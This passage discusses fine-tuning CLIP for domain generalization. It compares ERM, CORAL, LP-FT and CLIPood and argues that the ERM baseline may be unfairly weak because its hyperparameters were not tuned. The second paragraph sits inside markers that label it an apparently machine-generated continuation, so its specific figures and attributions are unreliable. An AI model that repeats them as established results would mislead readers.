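Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM made it worse on both groups of images, and CORAL, an alignment method, did slightly worse still. Methods that stay close to the pretrained weights or features did much better. LP-FT, which like STEP trains the final classifier before the rest of the network, beat ERM by only 0.8 points on the unsplit data.

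The ERM baseline may be unfairly weak, though. Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's creators recommended instead of DomainBed's random search. Settings designed for ResNet-50 could change CLIP's weights too quickly and destroy useful features. ERM scored 85.2% on PACS with CLIP, no better than with ResNet-50, which suggests that something like this happened. A tuned ERM might recover part of the 12.6 points by which CLIPood beats it on the full datasets. The comparison includes neither a tuned ERM nor any of the main staged alignment methods, so we can't tell whether staging would still help once a method has preserved CLIP's pretrained features.
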